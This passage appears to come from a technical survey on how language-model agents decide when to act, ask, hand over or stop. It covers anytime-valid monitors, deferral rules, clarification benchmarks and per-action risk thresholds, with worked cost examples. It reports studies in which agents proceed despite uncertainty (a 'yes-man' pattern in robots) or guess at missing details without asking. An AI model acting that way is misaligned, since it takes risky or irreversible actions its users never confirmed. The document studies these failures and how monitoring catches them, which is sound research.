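Conformal prediction can also control one stage of a pipeline, but its guarantee then covers only that stage and the kind of input used for calibration. *DROM* (2026) describes a robot that uses prediction sets to route requests. If the set contains one skill, the robot runs that skill, and it takes an empty set to mean that no single skill fits. In its test, all the out-of-scope requests produced empty sets, as did 40 of the 50 requests that needed several skills, and those 40 went on to a language model for planning. The other 10 produced sets with one skill, so the robot treated long tasks as simple ones with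 apparent certainty.

### Monitoring at every step

A monitor that checks an agent repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A monitor that can stop the agent at any moment therefore needs an anytime-valid guarantee, which holds at every stopping time, even if the monitor stops the agent because the latest result looks bad.

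Such a guarantee can be illustrated with a bet. Suppose a failure rate of 10% is acceptable across a series of tasks. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each failure and by 0.8 after each success. At a failure rate of 10%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the series runs. Failures in all of the first three tasks would trigger the alarm, as would four failures in the first nine.

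Opoku and Banahene use a similar alarm that can run after every retrieval or tool call. Its guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that failures are caught. It also depends on a reliable measure of risk at each step, and an agent usually can't determine mid-run whether its last step was wrong. If the monitor uses the agent's own risk scores and these are too low, the stake may never grow.

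*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses an anytime-valid rule to decide when a language model should answer and when it should abstain. The test deliberately broke exchangeability by using a medical model that kept training while it answered a stream of healthcare exam questions, so the calibration data soon came from an older version of the model. In 20 repetitions at each of three error limits (20%, 25% and 30%), the running error rate never exceeded the limit. At the 30% limit, Conformal Selective Acting was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout while answering more than half of the questions. Each question ended with a single answer, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would perform for an agent whose early actions affect the rest of its run.

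## Deciding when to ask, pause or hand over

With conformal methods, a developer sets an error rate, and that rate determines how many questions the agent asks. The developer can instead assign losses to errors and questions, and have the agent choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow's rule, from 1970, applies to a classifier that either gives a label or abstains. A wrong label has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of λ, which is less than 1/2. As Lin and colleagues present the rule, the classifier should abstain when the probability of its best label is below 1 − λ, so that its chance of error exceeds λ. With λ = 0.2, it needs a probability of at least 0.8 to answer. Subramani and colleagues derived a threshold for tool calls that is the same rule with different values for right and wrong calls. An agent can apply the rule to a whole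 run by using its run confidence in place of the label's probability.

Chow's rule assumes that abstaining always costs the same. A handover doesn't, because the person who takes over can also be wrong. Learning to defer adds the person's own errors, so the agent hands over only when:

agent's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

Suppose the agent gets 30% of complicated refunds wrong and a colleague gets 29% wrong. The agent is very uncertain, but handing over would prevent only one error per hundred refunds, which may not justify the interruption. Developers can train the agent's predictions and its deferral rule together, but Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Mozannar and Sontag that common training objectives based on confidence can fail to produce the best combination even with unlimited data.

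### The same risk at different costs

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two actions, an edit and a payment. A wrong edit, which the agent can easily reverse, causes a loss of 1, and a wrong payment causes a loss of 100. Asking a person adds a loss of 2, and the person decides wrongly 5% of the time.

| Action | Expected loss if the agent proceeds | Expected loss if it asks |
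|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.05 |
| Payment | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 |

The agent should make the edit and ask about the payment. More generally, let p be the agent's risk of error, q the person's, C the cost of an error and a the cost of asking. Asking is better when:

p > q + a/C

For the payment, the threshold is 0.05 + 0.02 = 7%. For the edit, it is 205%, so the agent should never ask. Using a single threshold for both actions makes the agent either ask needlessly about edits or make risky payments without asking.

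### The same risk with different remedies

Even when two cases have the same risk and the same costs, help may be useful in only one of them. A customer can tell the agent which Saturday she meant, but nobody can find her a seat on a full flight. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the decision on the intervention advantage, the expected value of intervening minus that of continuing. If those are the only options, the agent should intervene when the advantage is positive. If it can also quit, it has to compare all three values. Suppose continuing is worth −0.6 and quitting is worth 0. If a handover is worth 0.7, the agent should hand over. If a handover is worth −0.3, the agent should quit, even though handing over is 0.3 better than continuing.

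Zhang and colleagues measured the value of each option by replaying recorded ALFWorld runs up to a chosen step and then carrying out every option from there. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and an expert took over after a handover. They then trained controllers with the same inputs and the same type of model to predict different quantities. A controller's regret is the average amount by which its choices fell short of the best option.

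| What the controller learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of intervening | 0.152 |
| Whether intervening would succeed | 0.124 |
| Value of intervening | 0.094 |
| Values of intervening and of continuing | 0.069 |

Predicting failure was the worst choice. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed across the whole range of scores. Recalibration can't separate them. In one test, it cut a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged at 0.318. Calibration still matters for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as p > q + a/C.

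Zhang and colleagues also tested their controllers live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handover. A controller that predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, only 40% succeeded, so handing over to GPT-5.4 did not reliably lead to success in this test.

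The scoring penalized a failed task as much as it rewarded a successful one, and on that scale the better controller scored only 0.030 higher than quitting every task at the start. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better moments. On other benchmarks, where the intervention was weaker or the risk score already separated the options, the reduction in regret was much smaller: 0.076 on ScienceWorld, 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, with an interval that included zero for HotpotQA.

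### When an intervention does harm

An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. Let r be the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. If a fraction p of runs would fail, intervening in all of them raises the success rate only when:

p > d / (r + d)

Even with a good failure detector, intervening can lower an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, and a monitor flags 80% of the runs that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed. If intervening rescues 20% of the flagged runs that would fail (r = 0.2) and ruins 20% of the flagged runs that would succeed (d = 0.2), it rescues 1.6% of all runs and ruins 3.6%, so the success rate drops to 88%.

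Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, found this pattern when one language model criticised another's work during a run. The interventions consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded, sometimes catastrophically. Even in favourable conditions, the possible gain was only about 1 to 3 percentage points. They recommend running a small pilot before deployment to estimate r and d. If d is larger than r, they recommend choosing among finished runs instead of intervening. A person who takes over the task may disrupt it less than a critic whose advice the agent has to interpret, so r and d need separate estimates for each kind of intervention.

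### Asking before the irreversible step

The advantage of asking depends on when the agent asks. In the earlier example of an irreversible flight change, a correct change was worth 10 and a wrong one −50, so going ahead with a confidence of 0.8 had an expected value of −2. Suppose asking the customer reduces the value of the outcome by 2 but raises the agent's chance of getting the date right to 95%.

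- Asking first is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 − 2 = 5.
- Reading the booking notes first is worth 7.5, less the small cost of reading them, if the notes settle the date half the time and the agent asks otherwise.

The agent gains by waiting to ask, as long as it asks before changing the flight. Once it has changed the flight to the wrong date, a question still incurs a penalty of 2 and recovers nothing. Lin and colleagues describe this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may bring useful evidence but risks an irreversible action.

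Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first steps of a run. This is compatible with asking before it is too late if the agent starts with harmless look-ups, because it can finish those without interruption and be checked just before it makes a change or a charge.

Even an accurate alarm helps little if it comes after the damage. If a monitor flags 80% of failing runs, but 60% of those alarms come after the agent has made a payment, it catches only 32% of failures in time. Late alarms are a realistic worry, since Li and colleagues found that confidence was nearly uninformative halfway through long research tasks, and agents in ALFWorld rarely recovered after their first error. Developers should therefore report both a monitor's AUROC and the share of failures it flags before the first irreversible action.

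### Asking the user or escalating to a colleague

Asking the user can clarify an ambiguous request, but it doesn't help when the user lacks the same information as the agent. For example, a customer probably doesn't know whether the refund system accepts partner vouchers, so the agent should look up the rule or escalate to a colleague.

Matsnev tested whether agents do better if they state these two kinds of doubt separately. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its request uncertainty from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. It also states its confidence in the action. In the two comparison methods, the agent states only this confidence, which one method also stores in the history. The agent can still ask for clarification in both.

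The tests used versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half of the requests left out details. A request for a black leather bag might become a request for a bag, or "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and carried on. Five models, including GPT-5.1, attempted 100 tasks with each method in each environment.

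The table shows F1, averaged over the models. F1 combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned incomplete tasks) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks it asked about). The last row is calculated for an agent that asks about every task, which would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Action confidence only | 0.18 | 0.39 |
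| Action confidence, stored | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The prompt that asked for separate ratings of the two kinds of doubt clearly beat the other prompts, but not a policy of always asking. The separate ratings classified 49% of WebShop tasks correctly on average, which is no better than chance, and 68% of ALFWorld tasks. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete WebShop requests.

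No threshold suited every model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on ALFWorld increased DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. Average success across all five sets of tasks was slightly lower with the separate rating (27.0%) than with confidence alone (28.6%). Matsnev attributes this to the extra reasoning the rating requires, though a difference of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

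An agent can track which details of a tool call are still open instead of asking the model for one rating. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking the possible values of each tool parameter. The method separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model will predict. It scores each possible question by its value of information, minus a penalty that discourages redundant questions. If a customer's words leave two possible dates but only one possible booking for a `change_flight` call, asking about the date might be worth the penalty, while asking about the booking would be pointless.

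Their agent covered 7% to 39% more on ambiguous tasks than the baselines and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. Using the same measure as a training signal raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls tools when it should. The approach suits requests that a tool's parameters can express. It would not reveal that the customer has a connecting flight, because `change_flight` has no parameter for one.

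### Coding agents that ask or assume

Programming requests often leave out details, and an agent can write working code for the wrong purpose. *ClarEval*, a 2026 benchmark, measures the effect by removing goals or premises from 750 programming problems or making their terms ambiguous. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for developers, reports that the baseline solved 8.9% of the ambiguous versions and 89.0% of the clarified ones. That gap is an upper limit on how much asking can help, because it assumes the agent asks the right questions.

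Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified after removing information from the tasks. In their system, one agent reads the record of the run and looks for missing information, while a second edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to the article for developers, an agent that could not ask resolved 54.8%, and one with the full instructions resolved 70.4%.

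In the same article, the two-agent system asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Tasks | Number | Resolved without questions | Resolved by the two-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System asked | 344 | 44% | 66% |
| System did not ask | 156 | 78% | 77% |

The system usually didn't ask questions on tasks that an agent could solve without asking. This is good evidence that it chose sensibly, but without results for the same 156 tasks with full instructions, we can't tell whether a few more questions would have helped there too. Nor does it show whether any probabilities the system states are accurate. The original abstract describes the system as having "well-calibrated uncertainty", but what appears to be a later version describes only its information-seeking as well-calibrated.

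The benefit of asking depends on the model. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier study that also removed details from SWE-bench Verified, found that interaction helped less as models improved from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and that Llama 3.1 70B's questions were not specific enough. Agents may also fail to notice what is missing. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often misses necessary questions because it relies on the model to decide whether to ask. CONTRA instead looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With a limit of five questions, it had a higher F1 than three competing methods on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results come from the paper that proposes CONTRA and use a different benchmark, so they need independent confirmation.

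### Agents that proceed when they should stop

Robots also fail to ask when they should, which can have physical consequences. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether robotic agents abstain when they should. Lin and colleagues summarise the result as a "yes-man" pattern, in which agents go ahead despite uncertainty about what they see and about the physical situation. They add that poor calibration may not be the cause, because a model can produce a useful warning that the rest of the system doesn't use. In that case, better confidence estimates would not help unless the system acted on them, for example by blocking an action when the estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

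Declining to act is also different from asking, because a helper who sees an agent do nothing doesn't know which detail to supply. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to place pieces according to a helper's instructions. As the instructions became more ambiguous, the models took no action more often, but they seldom asked what the helper meant. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6.2% of turns with images and 8.8% of turns with text, and GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% and 1.6%. Both asked too rarely for the study to establish whether they asked at the right moments.

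### Too many questions and approval fatigue

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help an agent resolve more tasks. With Kimi K2.6, Edwards and Schuster's system asked questions on about 87% of tasks, averaging 8.7 questions on each of those tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it asked on about 69%, averaging 3.1. The Kimi version asked about 3.6 times as many questions over the whole benchmark, yet both versions resolved 69.4% of tasks. The simulated user answers the eighth question as readily as the first, so the benchmark score doesn't reflect the burden that extra questions would place on a real user.

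Real people may start to approve requests without reading them. The earlier formula leaves this out because it assumes that the person decides afresh with a fixed error rate. Suppose instead that the person sees the agent's draft and approves or rejects it. Let m be the share of wrong drafts that the person approves by mistake, and suppose for simplicity that they never reject a right one. Asking is then worthwhile when:

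p > a / ((1 − m)C)

For the payment, with a = 2 and C = 100, the threshold is 2.7% if the person misses a quarter of the wrong drafts and 20% if they miss nine in ten. The threshold rises because less careful approval catches fewer errors.

Asking for approval less often can therefore stop more errors. Suppose an agent drafts 200 payments a day, 4 of them wrong. If a person reviews all 200 and misses half of the errors because they are so used to approving, 2 wrong payments go through. If they review only the 40 riskiest, which include 3 of the errors, and miss a tenth of those, about 1.3 go through on average, including the one they never reviewed. These figures are invented, but a developer can measure the miss rate m by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue, which the system never executes even if someone approves them.

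Before a run starts, the developer can also reduce the number of approvals it will need. Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, which grants or withholds whole classes of action by level of risk. An agent that only answers questions about fares doesn't need the payment tool, and without it the agent can't make payments that someone would have to approve. Gating is cruder than a confidence threshold, but it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence being right.

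### What deployment logs can't show

Logs from a deployed agent can show how often it stops to ask and how often users interrupt it, but both rates are hard to interpret. Users may rarely interrupt because the agent works well, because they trust it too much or because they aren't watching. An interruption may mean that the agent made a mistake, or that the user thought of something else. Two agents that ask equally often may also face very different mixes of tasks.

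Comparing outcomes within the logs can be even more misleading. Edwards and Schuster's system resolved 66% of the tasks it asked about, about 22 percentage points more than in a run without questions. It resolved 77% of the other tasks, so someone who had only the 66% and 77% figures might conclude that asking does harm. Ordinary logs don't include the run without questions, which is needed to see the gain.

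Where a developer can replay the environment, they can run both options from the same point and compare the results. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) also re-executes agents, to judge 14 uncertainty estimators by how much they help with decisions about whether, where and how to steer a run. In Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, running both options took about twice as long as running one, but doing only a quarter of the extra runs, chosen where the controller was uncertain, preserved 92% of the gain.

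On a live system, the developer can instead randomise whether the agent asks or proceeds in some low-stakes cases, whatever it would normally do. With 200 cases in each group and success rates near 70%, the difference in success rate between the groups has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the trial can detect only large effects.

### Setting thresholds by action type

A developer with logged runs can combine these ideas to set a separate threshold for each type of action. The example uses invented figures for the airline agent's card charges.

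1. **Group the actions by the harm an error does.** Looking up a booking, changing a flight that the airline can change back, and charging a card belong in different groups, even if the same tool handles two of them. The type should reflect whether the action is still reversible at that moment.

2. **Estimate the costs and the reviewer's error rate.** Suppose a wrong charge costs 100, asking a colleague costs 2, and the colleague, who works out the charge independently, is wrong 5% of the time. The agent should then ask when its risk of error is above 7%.

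3. **Log each draft before execution and label it afterwards.** The log should contain the draft, the agent's stated confidence and whether the draft was right. Drafts that a person stopped need labels too, or the data will leave out the riskiest cases.

4. **Replace stated confidence with observed error rates.** The table shows 400 logged charges.

| Stated confidence | Drafts | Wrong | Expected loss if the agent proceeds | Expected loss if it asks |
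|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 200 | 4 (2%) | 2 | 7 |
| 0.93 up to 0.98 | 120 | 12 (10%) | 10 | 7 |
| Below 0.93 | 80 | 24 (30%) | 30 | 7 |

The agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.98. Over the 400 charges, this policy has an expected loss of 1,800, compared with 2,800 for always asking and 4,000 for never asking. Treating the agent's confidence as its actual probability of being correct would lower the threshold to 0.93 and raise the loss to 2,160, because the agent is overconfident in the middle group.

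5. **Allow for small samples.** The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is about 1% to 5% in the top group, which is safely below 7%. In the middle group it is 6% to 17%, so proceeding might be slightly better. But if the true rate is 6%, asking wastes only 1 per charge, while if it is 17%, proceeding loses 10 more than asking does. The agent should ask. For rare actions, even a perfect record proves little. An action with a 7% error rate has a 5.5% chance of showing no errors in 40 cases, so the agent should keep asking until the log is longer.

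6. **Send each question to someone who can answer it.** The developer should sort the errors in the log by cause. If most wrong charges came from an ambiguous request, the agent should ask the customer. If they came from misread fare rules, it should ask a colleague. If neither could have prevented the error, asking has no advantage and the agent should stop or use another tool.

7. **Test the policy on new tasks, then keep measuring.** The test should record total loss, questions per run, the share of errors caught before execution and the reviewer's error rate. Suppose the colleague's error rate rises from 5% to 15% once the questions start arriving. Asking then costs 17 per charge, more than the 10 from proceeding in the middle group. The developer should first try to restore the reviewer's attention, for instance by cutting questions about cheaper actions, and raise the risk threshold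 for charges only if that fails.
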